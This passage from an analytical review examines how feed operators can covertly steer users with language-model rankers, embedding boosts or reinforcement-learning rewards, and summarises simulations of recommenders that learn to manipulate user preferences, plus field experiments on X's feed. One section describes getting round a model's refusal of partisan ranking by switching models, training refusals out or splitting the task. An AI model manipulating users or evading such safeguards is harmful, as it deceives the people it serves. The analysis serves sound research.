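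It also doesn't show that language models are especially prone to amplify extreme content, because the embedding ranker, which had no instructions, scored 0.68 for problematic videos, higher than any of the language models. An operator can give a language model a written instruction to change the ranking. It could get a similar result with an embedding ranker, but it would first have to build a classifier and choose a multiplier.

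YouTube's near-chance figures cover only the order of 30 videos that YouTube had already selected for the user, not how it selected them.

### What a harmless word does

An operator may be able to shift a feed's politics without mentioning politics in its instructions. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the instructions contain only ordinary editorial words.

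Researchers gave posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit to three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each trial, a model received 100 posts and picked ten. It saw only the first 200 characters of each post's text, without author names or like counts. The opening line of the prompt had six versions. The neutral one was "Rank these posts", and the others asked for posts that were interesting to a general audience, popular, engaging, informative, or likely to start a debate. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, platform and prompt, so the models picked 54,000 posts from the 540,000 they were shown.

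Some biases reversed when the prompt's wording changed. When asked for engaging posts, Claude and Gemini picked posts that were clearly more toxic than average, and GPT-4o Mini picked slightly more toxic ones, but all three avoided toxic posts when asked for informative ones. An operator can therefore change the tone of a feed by changing one adjective in the prompt.

Other biases persisted under nearly every prompt. The models preferred posts with a high "polarisation score", and the neutral prompt produced the second-strongest preference of the six. This is the paper's main finding, but the score may largely measure whether a post is about the news. The average score was 0.45 on Twitter/X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, while news and social concerns made up 45%, 78% and 82% of the posts on those platforms. Pagan and colleagues used the same underlying model to score polarisation and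 to assign topics, which could explain the match. A preference for news over diaries and sport would still be a bias, but a less alarming one.

The political results matter more for the argument about "quality". Only the Twitter/X data allowed a guess at the post authors' politics, and about 43% of posts in that pool came from right-leaning authors and 18% from left-leaning ones. Averaged over all prompts and models, the left-leaning share was 9 percentage points higher among the selected posts than in the pool. It was almost 17 points higher with the prompt for debate and 14 points higher with "Rank these posts", but practically unchanged with the prompt for popular posts.

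The word closest in meaning to "quality" was "informative", which cut the share of right-leaning authors by about 12 points, more than any other prompt. Only "engaging" raised the share, by almost 4 points. An operator could therefore show fewer right-leaning authors by asking for informative posts, or more by asking for engaging ones, and neither instruction would look unusual in a published policy.

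The political tilt in which posts the models picked came through topic, tone and other features of the text that correlate with the author's politics. When Pagan and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which posts would be picked, the author's politics contributed almost nothing directly. Hiding authors' identities would not reduce the tilt, since the models were never given them.

These numbers are tentative, partly because the Twitter/X sample had only 279 authors. Two small language models inferred the authors' politics from their profiles and posts, and more than a third of the posts came from authors whose politics remained unknown. Newer models have since replaced the three in the study. The results also do not establish prejudice. If the right-leaning authors in this sample happened to write fewer informative posts, a fair human editor would have picked fewer of their posts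 too. The study cannot rule this out because nobody independently rated how informative the posts were.

The ambiguity helps an operator with a political aim, who can defend the word "informative" on its merits. A critic would have to show that the word was a pretext.

### Phoenix and Grox

X is the obvious place to look for this in practice. Its owner also owns the Grok language models and has repeatedly said that Grok will run the feed. According to Pagan and colleagues, Elon Musk announced in October 2025 that X would move its whole ranking system to Grok, which would process more than 100 million posts a day. By November, Grok was reportedly ranking the "Following" feed as well as "For You".

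X first released the code of its new system in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and expanded it in May and August. The code contains two systems with easily confused names.

Phoenix, X's transformer, predicts likes, replies and other actions from the user's history. X calls it "Grok-based", which refers only to the network's design and doesn't mean that a chatbot reads and judges each post. Phoenix uses hash functions to look up embeddings, which are learned numbers for an item or account, without analysing any text. On this description, a post's politics affects its Phoenix score only indirectly, through the kinds of people who tend to react to such posts.

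Phoenix also scores each candidate post separately. It can use the user's history but not the other candidates, so a post's score does not depend on which others are in the same batch. The language models in the two experiments instead received a whole list and ordered it by comparing the items, which makes it harder to explain any single item's position.

Grox, the separate service that reads posts to classify them and enforce policy, can also affect ranking. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale traced the data in and out of Grox and found that it writes scores for ranking replies. The newsletter also found that Grox reads information about a post's author and the user's recent posts, so its judgements need not rest on the text alone. Onyx Digital Intelligence (2026) found that Grox's rules on reply spam include a threshold of 1,000 followers and exempt some prominent accounts.

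X uses software that reads posts, and the software's output affects how replies are ranked, but this does not mean X ranks the main feed by viewpoint. A system can read 100 million posts a day to catch spam without recording which party they favour. Neither the announcements nor the public code makes clear what the reading is for. According to a code reading on DEV Community, the public code omits exactly how the live feed uses the software's judgements. Leibniz-HBI had raised the same uncertainty about Grok's role after the January release.

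X may be moving further towards ranking by content. On 20 October 2026, *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* in Tom's Guide reported that Musk had announced two changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. The feed would then have to give more weight to something else, which could be the meaning of a post but could just as easily be time spent reading or the closeness of two accounts.

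X already has a service that labels posts and a scoring formula that multiplies some scores by fixed factors. Adding a viewpoint label and a matching factor would be a small engineering task, though there is no public evidence that X has done it.

### Steering without reading a word

A sceptic can reply that the referendum example overstates the advantage of content models because it compares a classifier with a list of accounts. An operator with good behavioural data has a better option than a list.

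Suppose the operator knows of 500 users who support Yes and 500 who support No. If 20 of the Yes supporters and two of the No supporters like a new post, the post probably favours Yes, whoever wrote it. The operator can apply the same idea to all posts at once if its system learns an embedding *v* for each post from users' reactions. It averages the embeddings of posts that Yes supporters liked, subtracts the average for No supporters, and calls the result *d*. It then changes each post's score from *s* to

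*s*′ = *s* + β(*d* · *v*)

where β sets the strength of the push. Posts that resemble the favourites of Yes supporters move up. The software reads no text, and no employee draws up a list of accounts to promote.

This leaves content models with an advantage only on posts that have had few reactions. That advantage may hardly matter for promotion, since the operator can let a post collect some likes and boost it afterwards. But an operator who wants to stop an argument from spreading has to act before the reactions come in, and only a content model makes that possible. The classifier's mistakes also do the most visible damage when it is used for suppression.

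Behaviour-based feeds can acquire a political slant without anyone ordering it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. Nature Asia (2026) summarises another in which the feed showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets. An operator can keep the slant if it likes it, or change the ranking weights if it does not. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed that platforms change these weights often, so one more change would attract little notice.

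All this counts against the claim that content-based curation gives operators a new power, but much less against the claim that it makes an existing power easier to use. To build *d*, an operator needs engineers, a set of users with known politics, and a separate effort for each new issue. Changing a prompt takes only one person with access to it.

### Rules that people can read

A stronger reply is that plain-language instructions make manipulation easier to expose. If an operator writes "demote posts that criticise the government", an employee can leak the instruction, a court can demand it, and anyone who reads it will understand it. A bias that a model has learned from billions of clicks isn't written down in this way, which was essentially Leibniz-HBI's complaint about X.

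The effect of a written instruction is also easy to isolate in an experiment. Both studies kept the model and the posts fixed, changed a few words of the instruction, and measured the result. Doing the same for a learned bias would mean retraining the model on different clicks, which few people outside the company could afford even if they had the data.

Reading a ranking instruction reveals bias only if the bias is written into it. The neutral-sounding prompt "Rank these posts" raised the left-leaning share by 14 points. Outsiders therefore also need to test the instruction on posts whose politics they already know, using the exact prompt and model, which operators usually keep secret. If a secret prompt contains a readable biased rule, a lawsuit or leak can still expose the operator, but the rule's readability doesn't help users in their daily use of the feed.

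### When the model refuses

Unlike a multiplier, a language model can also refuse an instruction. In a variation of their test of topic against political side, Ghasemian and colleagues told the models to prioritize both partisan content and relevance to the topic. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 complied.

Sol was also the only model that did not move problematic videos up the ranking under the plain matching prompt. The researchers suspect that a similar safeguard was the reason, but they could not observe it. The difference must come from something particular to Sol rather than from greater capability, because Qwen3.8 is also a recent model.

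Refusal is a weak protection against operators. An operator whose model refuses can switch to one that doesn't, or train the refusals out of an open-weight model. A company like X can use a model from its own laboratory. The operator can also divide the task so that no single request is partisan, by asking a model to score each post's political leaning, as GPT-4o-mini did for every video in the YouTube study, and then multiplying the scores in ordinary code. Sol might refuse to label posts too, but the study did not test this. A model is even less likely to refuse a request for "informative" posts, since that is a normal thing to ask for.

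A model's refusal probably works best against a company that is only half committed to manipulating users, rents the model from an outside provider, does not want the trouble of replacing it, and has employees who would notice the error messages.

### The same tools in other hands

Being able to redirect a feed with a sentence is as useful to users as to operators. The longer prompt in the YouTube experiment reduced extreme content below YouTube's own level, which many users would welcome. Ghasemian and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and others in which reranking posts that expressed partisan hostility changed how people felt about the other side. Some services already let people direct their own feeds. On Attie, Bluesky users describe the posts they want. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky as a feed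 that users can inspect and change.

A user who writes the instruction knows about it and benefits from it, so it is not covert influence for someone else's ends. But the user does not control how the model interprets it. Attie runs on Claude, and in Pagan and colleagues' tests an earlier Claude model under-selected right-leaning authors more strongly than the other two models did. Someone who asks Attie for informative posts might get a political tilt that neither she nor Bluesky asked for. Nobody would have manipulated her, but the tilt would be as hard for her to notice as a deliberate one.

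An operator can mean well and still act without users' consent. Suppose a platform used the longer YouTube prompt without telling anyone because it sincerely believed that people would be better off. This would not be manipulation as defined here, since the influence would serve the users. But users would have only the operator's word for that, and changing one line of the hidden prompt could make it serve the operator instead.

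### When each side is right

How much content models help a manipulative operator depends first on what the operator wants to promote. A shop that favours its own batteries, or a platform owner who wants a larger audience for his own account, can already identify what to promote. They only need to multiply its ranking score, and a model that reads text adds almost nothing. The model becomes valuable when the operator wants to promote an opinion, because it can find that opinion in thousands of posts by people the operator could not have listed.

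If posts gather reactions quickly and the operator can wait, the operator can use behavioural data to find most of the posts a content model would identify. Content models are clearly better for items that are new or have few viewers, and for stopping something before it spreads.

Whether ranking by content makes manipulation easier also depends on who controls the model and its instructions. The argument that it does is strongest when the operator runs its own model, keeps the prompt secret and can change it without many colleagues knowing. The objections are strongest when an outside provider supplies a model that refuses partisan instructions, or when the operator publishes the prompt and lets others run it on posts they choose. Under those conditions, a content-based feed could well be harder to abuse than one trained on clicks, because a critic could change one word of the prompt and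 measure how the ranking changed. Most large platforms today are much closer to the secret arrangement. X is somewhere in between, since it has published a good deal of code but not enough to reproduce its live feed.

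## Systems that learn to change their users

An operator that boosts an account or asks a language model for a certain kind of post has to decide what it wants people to see. But a recommender can also shift people's preferences without anyone choosing a direction. This can happen if the operator trains it to maximise clicks over weeks or months, rather than only on the next post, and if some recommendations make a user more likely to click later.

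### Two clicks instead of one

The usual way to train such a system is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually settles on the actions that earn the most. Four terms describe the problem:

- The *state* *s* is what the system has recorded about the user, such as recent recommendations and clicks.
- The *recommendation* *a* is the item it shows.
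- The *transition* T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that showing *a* to a user in state *s* leads to state *s*′.
- The *discounted return* is the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less: *G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next click counts. Near 1, a click next month counts almost as much as a click now.

Suppose each click earns one point and the system can show one of two items. The user clicks on item A with probability 0.5, however often she sees it. She clicks on item B with probability 0.3 the first time, but seeing it raises that probability to 0.9 for the next time.

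A system that looks one step ahead picks A. Over two steps, showing A twice gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks on average, while showing B twice gets 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, so B is better. If the second step is weighted by a discount factor γ, A gets 0.5 + 0.5γ and B gets 0.3 + 0.9γ. B is then better when 0.4γ > 0.2, or γ > 0.5.

The longer a change to the user lasts, the more the system gains from it. If B's effect is permanent and the user keeps coming back, even a fairly impatient system will choose B. A yields 0.5/(1 − γ) and B yields 0.3 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ), so B yields more whenever γ is above one third. At γ = 0.9, A yields 5 clicks and B yields 8.4.

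This reward isn't defined in terms of preferences, and the system needs no concept of them. It only has to find that users who saw B early clicked more later. Click data doesn't show whether the user discovered a channel she would always have liked, acquired a new taste, or developed a habit she regrets.

### What the log leaves out

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) adds the user's preferences to the model as a hidden variable, θ. To show why this is needed, the paper describes two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

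Once the model includes θ, a recommendation can raise reward in two ways. It can suit the user's existing preferences, or it can change θ so that later recommendations succeed more often. Designers want the system to do only the first, but a click brings the same reward either way. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a system manipulates users' opinions through its recommendations as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement.

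They distinguish between a system that could learn to tamper and one that does. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's preferences (θ) and would get more reward by doing so. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

This second definition is precise, but researchers can build the world needed for the comparison only in a simulation. It also covers welcome changes, such as when a music service introduces a listener to jazz because she will then listen more. The variable θ is broad, since Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably.

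### A bonus for the right opinion

So far, the operator has not sought any particular change. Suppose it now wants users to favour a certain political party and has a third item, C, that persuades them to do so. A user clicks on C with probability 0.2 and on the next item with probability 0.5. Showing C yields 0.7 expected clicks over two steps, compared with 1.2 for B, so a system that maximises clicks never shows C.

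The operator then adds a bonus of *b* points for each user who comes to favour the party. C now earns 0.7 + *b*, which beats B if *b* exceeds 0.5. If C converts only one user in ten, it earns 0.7 + 0.1*b*, and *b* must exceed 5. An operator that values a convert at more than five clicks would therefore give up some engagement to get one.

The bonus makes the change in preference the operator's goal rather than a side effect. The attack is therefore deliberate, even if nobody at the company knows which posts will persuade people. Training finds those posts by trial and error, and they may differ for each kind of user.

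In practice, the operator has to base the bonus on something it logs, such as clicks on posts that a content model has labelled as favouring the party.

### Provoking users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper without any such bonus. They simulated five users and showed each one 30 political posts, one at a time. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has three click probabilities, one for each kind of source. For example, the "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others.

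Users' preferences in this simulation change only when they see posts from the opposing side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the probability at 75%. The reverse holds for right-wing users, and centrists' preferences do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by Christopher Bail and others on exposure to opposing views, but call their version greatly simplified.

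The system used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999 to estimate the long-run value of each action in each state. Its only inputs were how many posts it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked.

With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing ones, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing posts, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts to the user, who had by then become more partisan. It swapped left and right for right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they already liked. The same phases appeared with simulated users that it had not been trained on.

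The provocation comes early because it takes several later posts to make up for the clicks it loses. Suppose the random factor averages 1.1. Showing the strong left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3 (0.4 − 0.1) but raises her chance of clicking on each later left-wing post by 0.04. The provocation therefore increases total clicks only if at least eight left-wing posts follow.

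This is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm will find such a strategy if preferences respond in this way, but not that they do. In the simulation, preferences can change only in ways that earn more clicks later, and users who dislike what they see can't leave.

It is also unclear how much the strategy gained. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever has done best, which earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on tampering even though another policy was about as good. However, about a third of the crude rule's random posts came from the side the user opposed, so it polarised people too, though by accident.

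### Short-sighted training is not a complete defence

One precaution is to reward the system only for the next click. In the two-item example, a system with γ = 0 always picks A. But Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that other parts of the training process can still lead a system to pursue long-term reward.

*Auto-induced distributional shift* occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it receives. Suppose an operator scores a recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions, but also by driving away people who are hard to predict or changing the interests of those who stay. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cause such shifts *hidden* if the learner would not act on it even with unlimited capacity and training.

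Researchers built a small game to test whether a training method keeps the incentive hidden. In each round, the learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses one point in the next. A learner trained only on the current round should always defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means later rewards are affecting the learner's choices.

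Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, led many learners to cooperate, especially in large populations. Each learner still trained on immediate reward, but the selection step favoured those benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 also failed in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

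A second experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Its assumptions about preferences are simple:

- Interest in whatever type of article the site puts on top always rises. Krueger and colleagues base this on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more after seeing it before.
- Users visit more often if the top article interests them, so some types come to dominate the site.

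A small neural network learned to predict which article each visitor would choose. Adding population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and sped up changes in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

The first assumption guarantees some drift, so the informative result is the extra drift that selection caused. Among learners with the same accuracy, those from population-based training shifted users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. This pattern also depended on the mix of users changing faster than users' interests did.

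Many real operators select among systems in a similar way. A company might train every version of its ranking model to predict the next click, run several versions for a month, and keep the one with the highest engagement. If one version happened to make users keener on what it showed them, the company would tend to keep it without knowing why it did better. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, but the same reasoning applies if the trial is long enough for preferences to change.

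Another approach was to move learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked in the game but not on the simulated news site.

Even a system with no long-run incentive can change people by showing them things. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024), a paper partly by researchers at Meta, examines what happens when an operator ignores this effect. In its model, users' preferences drift towards whatever they select. The platform never recommends harmful items, but a user who rejects its recommendations may find some elsewhere.

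Let *p* be the probability that the user accepts a recommendation, and *h* the probability that she picks something harmful if she does not. An operator that wants clicks but also cares about harm might maximise

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)*h*

where λ sets the weight on harm. If preferences never change, *h* is a constant, and the expression equals (1 + λ*h*)*p* − λ*h*. This is largest when *p* is largest, whatever the value of λ. The operator's concern about harm does not alter a single recommendation. When preferences do move, *h* depends on what the user has been shown, and a policy of maximising immediate clicks may no longer be best. An operator that assumes fixed preferences still influences its users, but its calculations leave that influence out.

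### Rewarding a chosen opinion

In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated an operator that rewards the system for a political result. Each user has a belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and each post has a position on the same scale. The belief moves in proportion to *d*(1 − *d*²), where *d* is the post's position minus the user's belief.

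Under this rule, a post pulls a user towards it if it is close to her own view and pushes her away if it is distant. For a user at 0.3, a post at 0.5 gives *d* = 0.2 and a value of 0.19, which moves her to the right, towards the post. A post at −0.8 gives *d* = −1.1 and a value of 0.23, which also moves her to the right, but away from the post. A user's beliefs move more as she clicks more, on the theory that she has come to trust the platform, and they move less near the extremes. Users click mostly on posts close to their own views, and they may leave if they see too little that they like.

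Sparr trained three systems with the same algorithm and changed only which clicks earned a reward. He compared them with random recommendations and with a fixed rule that tries various posts and then repeats the most successful kind. All five served the same 1,000 simulated users.

| What the system did | Click rate | Users who left | Where beliefs ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed random posts | 17% | 100% | Almost unchanged |
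| Followed the fixed rule | 61% | 20% | Seven narrow clusters |
| Maximised all clicks | 60% | 15% | Mostly near −0.5 and 0.25 |
| Maximised clicks on far-left and far-right posts | 59% | 18% | Near −0.8 and 0.8 |
| Maximised clicks on moderate posts | 51% | 23% | Near −0.25, 0 and 0.25 |

The system rewarded for extreme content learned to introduce it gradually. It first showed mildly partisan users posts that matched their views, which made them more engaged, and then switched to more extreme posts. It did worst with centrists, who started furthest from the extremes, and close to half of them left.

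Sparr counts the lower click rates and greater loss of users as a strong argument against deploying such a system. But the polarising system's click rate was only one percentage point lower than that of the system that maximised all clicks, and it lost only three more users in every hundred. Chance could explain differences this small, and an operator with a political motive would hardly notice them. Moving people towards the centre led to much larger losses, probably because repulsion helps to push people outwards but not inwards.

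These figures depend on formulas that Sparr chose, with no data from real users. He presents the work as a demonstration that such manipulation is feasible, and does not suggest that any company is doing it. The most useful result is that the operator had to supply only a political label for each post and a list of the labels that earned points, and training was then enough to produce the manipulation.

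That list would be damning evidence if it leaked. An operator that only counted clicks over a longer period would leave nothing as damning, and could truthfully deny having tried to move users toward any particular opinion.

### Thrillers at the top of the list

*Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems* (Mondragón Briseño, 2024), a simulation study from Delft University of Technology, covers a simpler case, in which the operator sets the direction by hand and the system never plans ahead. It modelled 150 readers with data from the book site Goodreads. Over 500 simulated days, readers asked for recommendations at different rates and usually picked a book near the top of the list. In one version the list followed each reader's tastes, and in another the operator secretly put thrillers first.

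In this model, a reader's "preference" is a count of what she has read in each genre. Change is one minus the cosine similarity between the counts at the start and at the end, so 0% means the proportions stayed the same. Preferences changed by an average of 2.58% without the boost and 9.79% with it.

If a reader has read ten romances and then reads five thrillers, and no book belongs to both genres, the cosine similarity is 10/√(10² + 5²) = 0.894, a change of 10.6%. So the secret boost had roughly the same effect as adding one thriller for every two books a reader had already read.

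A reader who hated all five thrillers would get the same score. But the profile affects later recommendations, because the system uses it to find similar books. A manual boost can therefore keep affecting recommendations after the operator removes it, through the reading history it created.

When half of the readers knew about the boost, the average change fell to 4.01%, and to 3.64% when readers also saw what similar readers had chosen. In the model, anyone who knows about the boost receives an unboosted list, which is a much stronger intervention than a label, so these results aren't evidence that disclosure works. The 4.01% figure is also puzzling, because if half of the readers changed by 9.79% and half by 2.58%, the average would be about 6.2%. Mondragón Briseño remarks that the fall is larger than proportional, but the rules of the model don't obviously explain why.

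### Do click-maximising systems make people predictable?

The best-known version of the worry comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argues that the way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, he says, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes. He presents this as something social media already does, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

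The argument conflates two things that a system could maximise, the accuracy of its predictions and the number of clicks. If an operator rewards accuracy, as on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, more predictable users directly improve the score. If it rewards clicks, predictability matters only when it comes with more clicking. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but produces no reward. A system can get more clicks from a user who clicks on politics 90% of the time and sport 10% than from one who clicks on each 50% of the time, and the first user is also more predictable. But the system would do just as well with a user who clicked on both 90% of the time, and her interests would not have narrowed.

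A system that learns to change its users would not necessarily make them extreme. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated system made partisans more partisan because that was the only way to raise their click rates. Sparr's simulated system, which maximised all clicks, drew people into two clusters but left fewer at the extremes than at the start. Both used reinforcement learning with a reward for clicks. Their results differed because they assumed different things about how people change, and neither assumption came from measuring users of a deployed recommender.

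CITRIS, a University of California research institute, says a study by Micah Carroll, Russell and others revealed that certain recommenders try to manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and mood. The study, which also proposes ways to penalise such shifts, again demonstrates that the incentive can work. But its experiments used simulated users, so they can't show whether Russell is right about existing platforms.

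Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell says, but doubts whether this is happening now. He argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from doing so is likely to be lost in the noise or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. He also argues that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may make her next clicks easier to predict, but this gives her information and need not change what she wants.

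Noise is less of a problem for a large platform than it may seem. Suppose one ranking policy raises the click rate a month later from 5% to 5.1%. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment with one observation per user would need about 760,000 users in each group to detect this reliably, and the biggest platforms have hundreds of millions of users. It is still hard to work out which of the thousands of posts a user saw that month made the difference, which a system has to do to plan a sequence of recommendations. Sparr describes a partial remedy in which the system repeats the same kind of recommendation several times so that small effects add up. The selection process that Krueger and colleagues studied avoids the problem altogether because it only has to compare whole systems.

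The other difficulty for Russell's claim is that many feeds may not plan ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that Facebook and other major platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning. Their examples from Facebook include a general software platform for reinforcement learning and a system that controls how often the company delivers a product to users. Facebook has also at least experimented with using reinforcement learning for notifications. None of this establishes that a main feed learns to change its users' tastes.

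X's 2026 releases describe a deployed feed in much more detail and are more recent, and they suggest that it is a one-step system. The published formula is a weighted sum of the user's predicted reactions to a post, with no separate term for how the post might change the user later. Long-run effects could still influence the feed, because X also adjusts the weights over time. If it keeps whichever weights lead to the most use over several weeks, it is selecting for longer-term effects that the formula leaves out.

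Franklin (2022) argues in a set of workshop slides that recommending a narrow selection makes users more alike and easier to predict, which benefits the system's owners even when nobody planned it. This claim is more modest than Russell's and perhaps more likely to be true. However, clicks become easier to predict whenever users have fewer options, whether or not their tastes have narrowed. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) say in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* that the evidence for the first three ideas is mixed, and complain that almost every paper defines them differently.

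Russell has therefore identified a real incentive, but the claim that it already drives the large platforms goes well beyond the evidence. An operator could test the claim by randomly assigning users to a ranker trained on the next click or to one trained on months of clicks, and running both long enough for an effect to appear. It would then offer everyone the same varied set of posts and check whether the second group's choices had become narrower or easier to predict than the first group's. Outsiders can't easily run this experiment because they don't control the training, and an operator that found an effect would have little reason to publish it.

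## Experiments on how far feeds and assistants move people

Researchers outside a platform cannot retrain its ranking model, but they can pay users to change a setting, reorder a feed inside the user's browser, or build an assistant and give it hidden instructions. They have tried all of these methods on thousands of people. The results bear on whether the system influenced people, whether its operator intended that, and whether the effect lasted. These are separate questions because a feed can influence people by accident, and the effect of a deliberate attempt can wear off within a day.

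Many of the effects are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers differ. An effect of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 55th percentile.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the "For You" feed, where an algorithm selects and orders posts, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing the two. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

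Before the study, 76% of participants were using X's default algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, one in which some chronological users switched the algorithm on and one in which some algorithmic users switched it off. Each experiment had a comparison group that changed nothing. In the table, positive numbers mean more engagement with X or more conservative views. Affective polarisation is how much more coldly people feel towards the other party than towards their own.

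| Outcome | Switched on, in SD (95% interval) | Switched off, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
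| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 |

People who switched on the algorithm moved to the right on policy and current events but kept their party loyalties. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

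The switch-on result comes from about 1,200 of the 4,965 participants. They were unusual in having gone out of their way to avoid the default. On average, they were also older and better educated than the other participants and used X more. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences did not change the results, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could still explain part of them.

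Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political outcomes. If switching it off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. The reported p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a fall of that size.

### Why switching off did not undo it

Suppose a user switches to the algorithmic feed, sees a post by a conservative activist and follows him. When she switches back to the chronological feed, she still sees posts from the activist the algorithm recommended, because that feed shows the accounts she follows.

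The data fit this explanation. Among people who began on the chronological feed, about 12% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8% of those who did not. Gauthier and colleagues also compared what the two groups would have seen in their chronological feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5), a 60% increase. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

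Another field experiment suggests that following new accounts can change attitudes. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign and gave some of them incentives to follow progressive-minded video creators. This group's policy attitudes moved left. A placebo group followed non-political creators, to help separate the effect of the content from the effect of more time on social media.

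None of this directly shows that the attitudes lasted. No participant in the X experiment used the algorithm for seven weeks, switched it off, and answered the survey again months later. The new follows are evidence that the exposure would continue, and the attitudes may well continue with it.

Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in X's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, liberal posts only 3% more likely, and posts from news organisations 58% less likely. The experiment did not measure intent, so it cannot rule out that an owner with conservative sympathies ordered this. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found a right-wing advantage in Twitter's algorithm well before Musk bought the company, and the analysis by Efstratiou and colleagues suggests how a ranking can favour one side without any political instruction.

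### The Meta studies of 2020

The X result at first seems to contradict the largest earlier research programme. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. This lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three related experiments, which removed reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources and removed political adverts. None of them changed polarisation or other political attitudes either.

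The contradiction mostly disappears when the same change is compared on both platforms. Switching the algorithm off for people who already had it had no political effect in Meta's chronological-feed experiment or on X. The X study also tested switching the algorithm on, which the Meta study did not. If Facebook's algorithm had already led people to follow certain pages and join certain groups, three months of chronological order would not have undone that.

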